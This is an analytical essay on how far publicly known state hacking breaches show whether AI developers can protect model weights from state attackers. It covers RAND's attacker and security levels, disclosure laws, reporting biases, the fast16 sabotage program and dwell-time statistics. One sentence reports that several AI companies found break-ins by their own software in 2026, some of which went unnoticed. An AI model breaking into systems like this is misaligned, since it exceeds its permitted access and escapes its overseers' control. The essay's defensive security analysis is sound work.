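# What publicly known state breaches can and cannot show about keeping a state attacker out

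## What is being claimed, and what record is it drawn from?

A state attacker is a government hacking service or a group that works for one. Several governments use such attackers to break into computer networks in other countries, mostly to steal secrets and sometimes to damage equipment. A few of these services have far larger budgets and staffs than the rest. Defense ministries have long asked whether anyone can keep one of them out, and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, now face the same question. The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

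Pessimists usually argue that nobody can keep a state attacker out, least of all a young AI company, because foreign states have broken into intelligence agencies and giant technology firms that spend enormous sums on security.

RAND makes the first half of this argument. It points out that organizations that invest heavily in security have still suffered severe breaches, and names several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, said in RAND's 2024 press release that "Even well-resourced organizations are susceptible to breaches." This claim is much weaker than "nobody can keep a state out", but readers often infer the stronger one. An opinion piece from spring 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, mentions Chinese operations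 against Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies a paragraph away from the view that defense is currently impossible for systems on the internet.

The cases that people reach for look like this:

- In Operation Aurora, intruders used targeted phishing (deceptive messages written for particular employees) to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies.
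- The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.
- In 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a trove of the CIA's own hacking tools.
- Chinese operators got so far into US telecommunications companies that US officials advised Americans to switch to encrypted messaging.
- In December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching systems at several US agencies, the CIA and FBI among them.

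Even a list of five entries mixes different kinds of case. One is sabotage, and readers cannot tell from the WikiLeaks announcement alone who took the tools, or for whom.

### Three versions of the claim

"Nobody can keep a state out" can mean at least three things.

(a) *No organization can ever keep a state attacker out.* Some experts hold this view. Opinions among the people RAND interviewed ranged from the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states to the claim that protection designed against organized crime would stop everyone.

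(b) *No organization connected to the internet can keep a state attacker out with today's commercial products.* The RAND report states its own belief that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The Cipher Brief piece has almost the same sentence but attributes the belief to "some experts".

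(c) *Today's AI developers could not withstand a top-priority state operation.* In 2024 RAND judged its highest protection level "currently not possible" to achieve. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that the leading AI labs were not safe from a state that made them a priority target.

Claim (a) implies (b) and (c), but neither of them implies (a). (b) could be true even if an isolated network with purpose-built hardware can keep a state out, and (c) could be true now and false in 2029. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI labs, data-center operators and government specialists, whose members founded their work on the view that (c) is true and fixable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put state-proof protection in place within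 six months of deciding to. Their design has no connection to any outside network, so they concede much of (b). The design is still a plan, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether any long-distance link between sites can be secured against a state.

The versions also call for different evidence. A single organization shown to have held off a top-priority operation would disprove (a), but no number of breaches could prove it, because the next defender might succeed. A break-in at an isolated military network is not evidence for or against (b), which concerns systems on the internet. Version (c) is about a few companies at a particular date, so a breach at a government agency bears on it only by analogy.

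### What counts as getting in, and who is trying

"Keep out" could also mean preventing either intrusions or breaches, which headlines rarely distinguish. An intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system or network, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A breach is an intrusion that reaches the data or systems the defender meant to protect. A spy who gets into the server that holds a lab's cafeteria menus has intruded, but the lab's model weights may still be safe.

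A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker exploits before the maker knows of it or has a fix, so the victim has no update to install. Many attackers don't need one. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw that the software's maker had patched more than two years earlier. An air gap physically separates a network from the internet and from other networks. It makes an attack much harder, though RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the 38 methods it lists for stealing weights.

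For the attackers themselves RAND has a scale of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which it drew up in consultation with experts. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, reprint the definitions in full. Each category describes the most that an operation has to work with:

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Example |
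|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state service |
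| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of a top state's highest priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have little money but a lot of access. From OC4 upward, attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An attacker at the bottom of the scale might spend a weekend running a downloaded tool against thousands of addresses to find any it can get into. At the top, an intelligence service might spend years on one company, placing a recruit on the staff and tampering with a supplier's equipment while its own researchers look for zero-days.

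The scale grades operations, so the same country can appear at several levels. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Knowing that a state carried out an operation therefore doesn't establish its category. In the intrusions of December 2026, for example, the intruders reportedly used an AI-driven program called Artex. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, tools like it flood targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. A state may well have been behind the intrusions, but this method is well below the limit of what a top-tier state can do, and its success against one network shows little about how a well-kept one would fare.

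The matching scale for defenders runs from SL1 to SL5, and each security level is what a system needs to thwart the attacker category of the same number. A company at SL1 keeps its data with a reputable cloud provider, updates its software reasonably often and asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. For SL5, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes weights kept in enclaves inside an air-gapped network, hardware that limits how much data can leave each enclave, and protected rooms that nobody enters alone. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify the report.

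RAND's wording gets more cautious as the levels rise. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. So RAND doesn't promise that a state will never get in, even at SL5, the highest level. Someone who takes "keeping a state out" to mean stopping every operation forever is asking for more than SL5, and will find (a) much easier to believe than someone who takes it to mean stopping most operations.

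### Where the record comes from

The public record is everything outsiders know about intrusions. It comes from about six kinds of sources, which differ in how they report intrusions. The Artex story appeared in several of them within a few weeks.

Official statements tend to give more detail about methods than about victims. According to the FBI's 13 November 2026 alert on Artex, as summarized in Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, intruders used the tool to automate everything from reconnaissance to data theft, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI did not publicly link the tool to the breaches at US agencies or to China.

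Company disclosures come from victims and from the makers of the software involved. Microsoft reported that a China-aligned group had used Artex against hundreds of organizations, but this does not establish that the same group targeted the agencies. Companies disclose less about their own defenses. Anthropic limits what it shares about its security controls to avoid helping attackers, as it explained in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence when a defense works.

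Security firms publish threat reports that name intrusion groups and describe their tools and trends in their activity. CrowdStrike, for example, found that China-related activity rose 150 percent in 2024. Such a figure reflects only what one firm could see, so it can rise because the firm is looking harder or has more customers.

Journalists are often the first to report a breach, relying on unnamed officials before the facts are settled. The link between Artex and the agencies rests on the New York Times report, and days later the extent of the damage was still unclear.

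Court files are far more precise, with a named defendant and an account of what was taken. But they exist only when there is someone to charge, so they cover insiders within reach of the police more often than officers of a foreign intelligence service. The most cited AI case involves an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. Thiergart puts the number of documents taken at more than 500.

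Leaks are the rarest source and the only one that regularly shows the attacker's side. The Washington Post reported in 2013, based on leaked documents, that US spy agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, a total that no victim could have supplied.

### From an event to a reader's conclusion

Six stages separate an event on a network from the conclusion that state attackers always get in. Each stage drops or mislabels some cases.

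1. *Attempt.* A state has to try. RAND notes that even the most advanced states mount their most highly resourced operations infrequently, so an organization with a clean history may have beaten such an attack or may never have faced one. From outside the two look the same.

2. *Success.* The attempt works or it doesn't, and most of the failures vanish from view here. Labels slip as well, because "success" can mean an intrusion or a breach. The CIA system in the December 2026 reports was an unclassified one for analyzing open-source intelligence, and a US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved. A reader who saw only "CIA" and "hacked" would have pictured something else.

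3. *Detection.* Somebody has to notice. RAND warns that most advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for skilled and long-running intrusion groups, go on for years before anyone discovers them. A breach that nobody has found yet looks like a successful defense.

4. *Disclosure.* The victim, or someone else who knows, has to make it public. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never come out.

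5. *Attribution.* Somebody has to judge who did it, and for whom. China denies the December intrusions. If the officials are wrong, the case is in the record under the wrong name, and if nobody had ventured a judgment it would not count as a state case at all.

6. *Inclusion in a list.* Finally an author picks examples, usually the famous ones. Microsoft is on RAND's list and on the Cipher Brief's, which looks like agreement, but they refer to different events. The Cipher Brief means a Chinese operation. RAND's footnote leads to a 2022 news story about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that stole some of the company's source code. RAND was illustrating that big spenders suffer breaches, and for that purpose the example is fine. A reader who takes the list for a list of state breaches has miscounted by at least one.

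Cases missing from the public record bias it in both directions. Breaches that nobody finds or reports make attackers look weaker than they are. RAND warns of this bias, noting that an analysis built only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. Attackers also look stronger than they are when their failed attacks leave no trace. A list of known breaches has both biases, and its length doesn't show which is larger.

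## Why do some state intrusions become public and others not?

On 9 August 2025, F5, a Seattle company that sells networking and security products, discovered an intruder in its systems. According to GeekWire, the intruder had kept long-term access to some of F5's product development systems and had stolen part of the source code of its BIG-IP line, along with details of software flaws. F5 blamed a state for the intrusion. It disclosed the intrusion in mid-October, more than two months after discovering it, and the US Department of Justice had permitted the delay for the last month of that time.

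After an intrusion is detected, the parties who know about it may include the victim, a security firm the victim has hired, a government that has been spying on the attacker, and a journalist who has heard about it from one of them. The intrusion becomes public if any one of them discloses it. In espionage cases they often all stay silent without coordinating, because victims dislike publicity, governments protect their sources, and spies, unlike ransom gangs, gain nothing by boasting.

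### The victim company

A company that has found an intruder has good reasons to disclose it. Its customers may need to change passwords or update software, and the news usually does less harm coming from the company than from somebody else. But the company may want to stay quiet while it is still trying to get the intruder out, and it has to consider its reputation, share price and legal risks.

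Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tried to measure how often companies keep cyberattacks quiet. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the study, they write that companies usually justify silence by saying the attack was too small to matter to investors. They think the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically.

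Amir, Levi and Livne studied attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015, comparing those that the company disclosed with those that it withheld and outsiders later exposed. When a company disclosed an attack immediately, its shares fell by an average of 0.3 percent over three days and 0.72 percent over a month. When outsiders exposed a withheld attack, the falls were 1.5 percent and 3.56 percent. The researchers conclude that companies hide the worse attacks. Investors might also be punishing the concealment, in which case the share prices would exaggerate how much more damage the withheld attacks did. But the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on what the attackers stole also suggest that the withheld attacks were worse.

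The study also uses the difference in market reactions to estimate that managers disclose an attack only once there is a 40 percent chance that investors already believe it has happened. Oddly, the companies that kept quiet faced a lower risk of lawsuits than those that disclosed, using membership of the high-tech industry as a proxy for high risk. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, this is because a company that is more likely to be sued also pays more for having hidden an attack.

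The data include only those withheld attacks that later came out anyway, and they came out in ways that rarely expose espionage. At the retailer Target, customers and credit card companies noticed the theft of card data. At LinkedIn, the hackers themselves published the stolen passwords to get help cracking them. A foreign intelligence service that copies engineering drawings leaves no fraudulent charges for customers to notice, and it doesn't seek outside help by publishing what it stole. If managers disclose attacks mainly when they expect to be found out, they should disclose state espionage least often. This is an inference from the 40 percent threshold, and the study did not test it on state cases.

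The same summary contrasts the roughly 300 attacks that public companies disclosed in those years with a Verizon count of more than 20,000 data breaches in the US private sector. The ratio of about 1.5 percent is not a disclosure rate, because most private-sector companies are not listed on a stock exchange and so have no stock-market investors to inform. Clear legal duties do seem to change how managers behave. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it where state law clearly required them to report it than where disclosure depended more on their own judgment.

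### What the law requires of companies

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required listed companies to announce serious cyber incidents under Item 1.05. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, a company has four business days to do this after deciding that the incident is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company may make that decision long after it discovers the incident.

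A company may also delay its announcement, at first for up to 30 days, if the Justice Department finds that announcing the breach would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. F5 (2025) told investors that the department had made such a finding on 12 September, 34 days after the company discovered the intruder. Officials would be likely to want such a delay in a case of state espionage. The delay is temporary, but a list of state breaches compiled in September 2025 would not have included F5.

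In May 2024 a senior SEC official discouraged companies from using Item 1.05, a mandatory heading, for incidents that were not material (Debevoise & Plimpton, *Lessons Learned*, 2025). Companies then moved such announcements to Item 8.01, a voluntary heading on the same form. Over the following two years, 29 companies filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, according to the law firm's count, cited by American Banker. The combined total is fewer than one announcement a week from a stock market with several thousand companies.

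A materiality test is poorly suited to catching espionage, because a state that copies files and breaks nothing may leave a company's sales and costs unchanged, at least for some years. The rule also doesn't require the company to describe how the attacker got in, so outsiders may learn little from a filing about how capable the attacker was.

Five financial trade groups want the SEC to drop the rule. They argue that a public filing shows other attackers which companies are vulnerable, and that AI tools can now watch the filings and scan the companies named in them. They would keep the confidential reports that banks already make to regulators. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supports mandatory reporting, told American Banker that calling such a filing a roadmap "is a stretch", because it doesn't have to mention the flaw or how the attackers got in. He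 seems right about that, but it doesn't address the trade groups' narrower point that the company's name alone is a useful signal. American Banker also cites assessments from 2024 and early 2025, before the Artex intrusions, that AI mostly speeds up familiar techniques.

SIFMA's *Reforming Regulation S-K’s Cybersecurity Disclosures (Joint Trades)*, a 2026 letter from several groups, argues that the voluntary heading and regular company reports are enough. The letter is well timed, because the SEC appears to be reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules line by line to cut whatever is immaterial or too prescriptive, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), from late November.

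A second American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will reach much further. Congress passed it in 2022, but it was not yet in force in late November 2026. The proposed rule would require about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors to report substantial incidents to the US cyber defense agency, CISA, within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reports that critics found the 2024 draft too broad and vague and said it clashed with dozens of existing rules. CISA missed several deadlines before sending a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still under review there on 11 November, and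 National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

CIRCIA covers espionage better than the securities rule does, because a substantial loss of confidentiality triggers it even if every machine keeps running. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would probably have to report. But the reports go to CISA, and the law exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The public will get only aggregated, anonymous findings, which could be very useful for counting intrusions, but an individual case will become public only if somebody else discloses it. The same is true of intrusions at the defense contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon, which number 72,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

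The European Union spreads its disclosure duties over several laws. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires organizations in listed sectors to warn a national authority within 24 hours of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the date from which makers of digital products must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. *Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Obligations* (Maddox, Pellicani and Stefanini, 2026) examines the Market Abuse Regulation, the closest European equivalent of the American securities rule. The regulation requires listed companies to publish information likely to move their share price significantly, though they may delay for a legitimate reason if they can keep the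 matter confidential.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who hears of it | State espionage it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, Item 1.05 | An incident that matters to investors | The public | Theft with no visible effect on the business; any victim without listed securities |
| CIRCIA (under review in November 2026) | A substantial incident in one of 16 sectors | CISA | Most small companies |
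| NIS2 | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | A national authority | Spying on defense and national security agencies, which the directive exempts |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data | A data protection authority; the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Theft of designs, source code or model weights alone |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Authorities and affected users | Break-ins with a stolen password at companies that make no digital products |
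| Market Abuse Regulation | Information likely to move a share price significantly | The public | Theft that investors would shrug off; unlisted victims |

Only the two rules for investors make a case public by default, and both depend on how significant it is financially. All of these duties apply only if the victim has noticed the intrusion.

### The victim agency

Government agencies have no shareholders to inform, but US civilian agencies must report cyber incidents to the federal government, and a 2014 law requires them to tell Congress about major ones within seven days. As a result, more people learn about an agency's breach than about a private company's, and some of those people have political reasons to disclose it. An agency may also disclose a breach because other agencies run the same software, or because the intruder stole its staff's personal records.

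Government agencies have stronger reasons than businesses to keep a breach secret. If an agency announces one, the attacker learns what it has noticed, and the agency may want to watch the intruder before removing them. If the network is classified, the breach may be classified too, in which case an employee who mentions it risks prison.

This probably tilts the record toward an agency's less protected systems. After the December 2026 intrusions, a US official could safely say that nothing classified was involved. If the intruders had got into a classified network, the official might have declined to comment, or the story might never have appeared. The agency breaches we know of may therefore be poor evidence for or against the security of hardened networks, because they mostly involve easier targets, and breaches of harder ones are the most likely to stay secret.

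### The security firm

Security firms see many intrusions because victims hire them or run their software. They publish some findings for free, sell fuller reports to subscribers, and sell protection. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue in *A tale of two cybers* that the free reports are mainly advertising for the paid reports and protection. A firm has trouble proving that its protection works, but it can show its staff's skill by publishing their analysis of a dramatic attack. Firms also have reasons to withhold findings, because publicly blaming a government may bring repercussions and they can no longer sell what they have given away.

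Maschmeyer and his co-authors conclude that an attack is more likely to get into a public report if it used an unusual technique, such as a zero-day, or if the victim or the attacker is high-profile. They base this on earlier research, public statements and an interview with a researcher at one prominent firm.

They tested this on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit groups, who have many enemies and little money for security products. Their dataset contains 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centers. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (about 4 percent) made it their main subject. When the firms attributed attacks on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88 percent of the time. The independent reports documented more operations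 by other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico, than by those three.

The 13 percent figure proves little by itself, because the actual share of targeted attacks aimed at civil society may also be only 13 percent. Maschmeyer acknowledged in an interview with Cybersecurity Dive that "We do not know how much is missing", since nobody has a more objective dataset for comparison. The independent reports can't serve as a benchmark, because the centers that publish them look for attacks on civil society. One of the best known of these centers is the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which Deibert directs.

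The case studies are more persuasive evidence that security firms underreport attacks on civil society. APT28 is a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. When the security firm SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign, 36 percent belonged to civil society, second only to the military. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society. One figure counts targets and the other counts reports, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests underreporting. Another group, Tropic Trooper, included Tibetan activists among its targets. A Trend Micro report on the group listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among the technical traces, but the text discussed only targets in government, health care, transportation and high-tech industry.

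The argument that nobody can keep a state out usually relies on cases with a famous victim, a feared attacker and often a clever technique. These properties also help get an attack into a public report, so such cases are probably over-represented among the state operations we hear about. By contrast, the Citizen Lab estimated that a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists cost about $1,000 in total, the budget of RAND's lowest attacker category. No commercial firm had reported on the campaign before the Citizen Lab did. The firm Recorded Future wrote about the same attacker six months later, by which time the attacker had become more sophisticated.

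I would not push this too far, because the study compares kinds of victim and has no data on how often top-priority operations succeed or fail. Expensive operations can be over-represented in threat reports relative to cheap phishing even if a great many of them have never been reported. The study does show that the mix of cases in threat reports can't be taken as the mix of cases in the world.

The attacker's nationality also affects whether an intrusion becomes public. In 2011 the American firm Symantec published a detailed analysis of Stuxnet, an operation that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. In *The rise of responsible behavior*, Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025) combined a statistical analysis of threat reports from 2010 to 2022 with a closer look at selected episodes. They found that Western firms' reports on Western attackers became notably fewer and less detailed.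 They argue that business motives drove publication in what they call the "Age of Innocence", and that firms have since increasingly weighed national security and geopolitics.

A falling count could also mean that Western services had become harder to catch, so the conclusion about motives depends more on the episodes than on the statistics. Whatever the cause, less is publicly known about Western operations, including those of the United States, which has one of the best-funded hacking services in the world. The public record is therefore thin for some of the attackers that the argument is about.

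Chinese firms fill a little of the gap. The BBC's *Why is it so rare to hear about Western cyber-attacks?* reports that the company 360 Security Technology claimed to have discovered 51 hacker organizations targeting China, but it did not respond to the BBC's request for comment. The total is hard to use without more detail.

### The government that knows from its own spying

Intelligence services sometimes learn about an intrusion by watching the attacker, before the victim notices anything. They then know more than anyone else about who did it, but also have the most to lose by saying so. If a service publicly names the unit that broke into a company, that unit will try to find out how the service knew, and the service may lose its access to the attacker. It can warn the victim privately instead. This may be partly why most of the state attacks known to RAND's interviewees never became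 public.

Governments publicly blame another state for an intrusion when they want something from doing so. In *The Challenge of Non-Western Cyber Attribution*, Hurel lists the purposes as signaling deterrence, building international pressure and justifying countermeasures. These give a government much more reason to name a rival than an ally. Western countries led the practice for over a decade, so the official part of the record consists largely of intrusions by their rivals. Hurel notes that China, Iran, Venezuela and Ethiopia now make such accusations too, each with its own interests.

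A government can also publish the method of an intrusion without naming the culprit, as the FBI did in its Artex alert. This gives defenders the information they need to protect their networks, but the intrusion can't be listed as a state breach unless the culprit is identified.

### The journalist

Reporters want to publish, and any editor will run a story about a breach at the CIA. When they hold back, it is mostly because they can't confirm the story or because officials persuade them that publication would do harm. They rarely discover an intrusion themselves. Somebody from one of the other groups has to tell them, and that person has a motive too, which may be alarm, a budget request, a quarrel with another agency or a wish to put pressure on China. When the source is an unnamed official, as in the New York Times story of December 2026, readers can't judge what the motive was.

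Journalists can report breaches outside the disclosure rules, since a leak needs neither a finding of material harm nor approval from the Justice Department. But they tend to cover famous victims. If a foreign intelligence service steals designs from a maker of specialist valves, the theft may never make the news, even if the operation was more impressive than the one against the CIA's unclassified system.

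Academic researchers occasionally detect intrusions as well as disclose them. In October 2018 the Citizen Lab revealed that someone had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, with the commercial spyware Pegasus, and linked the operator to the Saudi government. The lab found the infection only because it was already studying abuses involving the company that sells Pegasus. Of the 629 commercial reports that Maschmeyer and colleagues collected, eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

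## How many intrusions are never discovered?

Nobody can count undiscovered intrusions, but there is some indirect evidence. A few intrusions are discovered only after many years. Files stolen from the NSA, the main American electronic spying service, list foreign hacking operations that the agency was tracking, at least one of them apparently years before the public heard of it. In 2026, several AI companies reported break-ins by their own software, some of which the victims had missed.

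### fast16: built in 2005, published in 2026

In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security firm SentinelOne, described a sabotage program that nobody had publicly written about before. Its paper, *fast16* (2026), dates the program's components to between June and August 2005, based on time stamps that the developers' tools left in the files. Such time stamps can be forged, but the core component doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, which is consistent with a 2005 date.

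Most state malware steals files. fast16 corrupts arithmetic, in roughly these steps:

1. A carrier program copies itself between Windows 2000 and XP machines on the same network, using shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords.
2. On each machine it can install a driver, a piece of software that runs deep inside the operating system and inspects programs as the computer reads them from disk.
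3. The driver looks for programs built with Intel's compiler and compares their code with 101 rules.
4. Where a rule matches, the driver changes the program's instructions in memory. One of the changes inserts a block of calculations that rescales the numbers in three internal tables, so the program runs normally and gives slightly wrong results.

An engineer who doubted a result would probably repeat the calculation on another computer. Because the carrier spreads across the whole site, that computer would tend to give the same wrong answer.

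SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs the attackers were after. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, three engineering packages used for crash tests, structural analysis and water modeling. LS-DYNA appears in public reports about Iran's suspected research on nuclear weapons.

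The researchers found fast16 while trying to learn where the use of Lua, a small scripting language contained in several of the most advanced attack tools, began. They searched old malware collections for traces of Lua and found an ordinary-looking file called svcmgmt.exe. Somebody had uploaded it almost ten years earlier to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus engines and keeps them. Even in 2026, only one engine flagged the file, with limited confidence.

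It contained a leftover folder path from the developers' machine, ending in "fast16.pdb". The name fast16 had been public since April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, released stolen NSA files. The files included a list of driver names, with instructions for NSA operators who found one of these drivers on a computer they were breaking into. For fast16 the instruction was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

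For about nine years, anyone could have matched the name in the leaked list to the file in the archive, but apparently nobody did. SentinelLABS suspects that other old samples in such collections are important attack tools that no one has recognized.

The Chinese security firm Antiy disputes much of the story around fast16 but praises the technical work. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* rejects the headline claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. The five years run from when fast16 was built to when Stuxnet was discovered. Citing newspaper investigations, Antiy dates the first Stuxnet attack to 2007 or 2008 and the preparations to as early as 2005. The correction is fair, and it makes the time fast16 stayed hidden more striking, because Stuxnet was exposed two or three years after its first use, while fast16 was made public about 21 years after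 it was built.

Antiy also says that the United States built fast16, that it ran on industrial computers in Iran, and that Iranian investigators missed it even while searching for traces of Stuxnet. SentinelLABS does not say who built the program or where it ran. Antiy calls SentinelLABS's publication psychological warfare, timed to intimidate Iran when a new war looked possible. Its evidence for this motive is circumstantial, mostly the date of the conference talk and SentinelOne's government contracts. The two firms had already quarreled in public over the terms Antiy uses for American hackers.

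Neither firm names a victim. The copy on VirusTotal may have come from an infected machine or from someone's private collection. A careful list of state breaches therefore can't include fast16, because the public has the tool but no confirmed break-in. The case does show that a sabotage program of this quality can go publicly unrecognized for two decades, so a few years without a detected intrusion are weak evidence that nobody got into an organization.

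Failed attacks would be even harder to find. Before installing itself, the carrier looked for 18 registry entries left by common security products. If it found one, it stopped, unless an operator had forced the installation. An office with an ordinary firewall may therefore have escaped sabotage without anyone there knowing.

### The operations on the NSA's list

An NSA team called Territorial Dispute made the driver list. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers*, the agency set up the team after hackers, probably Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defense contractors in 2007. Its original purpose was to spot foreign state hackers early. Later it also warned NSA operators when another country's hackers were already on a machine, since those hackers might steal the NSA's tools or attract enough attention to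 expose everyone.

An operator ran scripts that searched the machine for traces of each known operation, such as file names, fragments of code or altered settings. The scripts identify the operations only by number, from Sig1 upward. In 2013, when the Shadow Brokers are thought to have got the files, the NSA was tracking at least 45 of these operations.

A Hungarian team led by Boldizsár Bencsáth of the CrySyS Lab spent a year matching the numbers to publicly known hacking groups and malware. When it presented its results in 2018, it had firmly identified only a handful and had plausible guesses about many others. It matched Sig1 to Agent.btz, a worm attributed to Russia that had got into the Pentagon's classified network, and Sig8 to Stuxnet.

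Sig25 turned out to be Dark Hotel, a group that spies on executives and government agencies and is thought to be South Korean. The NSA numbered its signatures in the order it created them, so the Hungarians could estimate when each one was added. The agency seems to have been tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools in 2011. The Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed the group in 2014. Dark Hotel had probably been active since 2007, so even the NSA may have taken several years to detect it.

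Subtracting the handful of identified signatures from 45 does not give the number of unknown state operations, some 40. The NSA used only two to five traces for most groups, while public researchers often collect dozens or hundreds, so a Sig number can belong to a famous group that nobody can recognize from so few traces. Some of the signatures describe American or allied tools. A signature might also stand for a single tool rather than a whole group, so two numbers could belong to the same attacker.

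The number of unmatched entries has also fallen over time. SentinelLABS, for example, later linked fast16 to the leaked files, though to the driver list and not a numbered signature. Each new match shows that the NSA had a name or a trace on file before the public knew what it referred to.

The total could be higher than 45. One note in the files reads "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK", so the NSA was finding software that it could not identify either.

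| Tool or group | Built or first active | Exposed in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | 2005 | 2026 | 21 years |
| Dark Hotel | 2007 | 2014 | 7 years |
| Flame, a spying kit attributed to Israel | 2007 | 2012 | 5 years |
| Stuxnet | 2007 or 2008 (Antiy's dating) | 2010 | 2 or 3 years |

The table contains only operations that somebody eventually exposed, so averaging the last column would not show how long operations usually stay hidden. Anything built in 2007 and still hidden would have a gap of at least 19 years, but it would not be in the table.

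Undiscovered intrusions may also cluster on the same machines. In March 2014 Kaspersky examined a computer at a research institute in the Middle East and found software from at least six different hacking groups, according to The Intercept. Experts associate the groups with Britain, the United States, Israel, France, a Spanish-speaking state and Russian speakers. A list of victims would include that computer only once, despite at least six intrusions.

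### Why published dwell times are too short

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. The best-known figures come from Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Most of these intruders were not spies, and the median for espionage cases was much longer, at 122 days. Intrusions involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM had an average dwell time of 393 days.

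Even the espionage figure is probably too low, because dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody discovers. Suppose ten spies get into ten companies on the same day. Six of the companies find their intruder, after 5, 10, 20, 60, 120 and 200 days. The other four never do. An investigator who sees only the six known cases will correctly report a median of 40 days. The median for all ten companies is 160 days, because the four undiscovered intrusions count as the longest. If more than half of the companies never found their intruder, there would be no median for the whole group, although the discovered cases would still have one.

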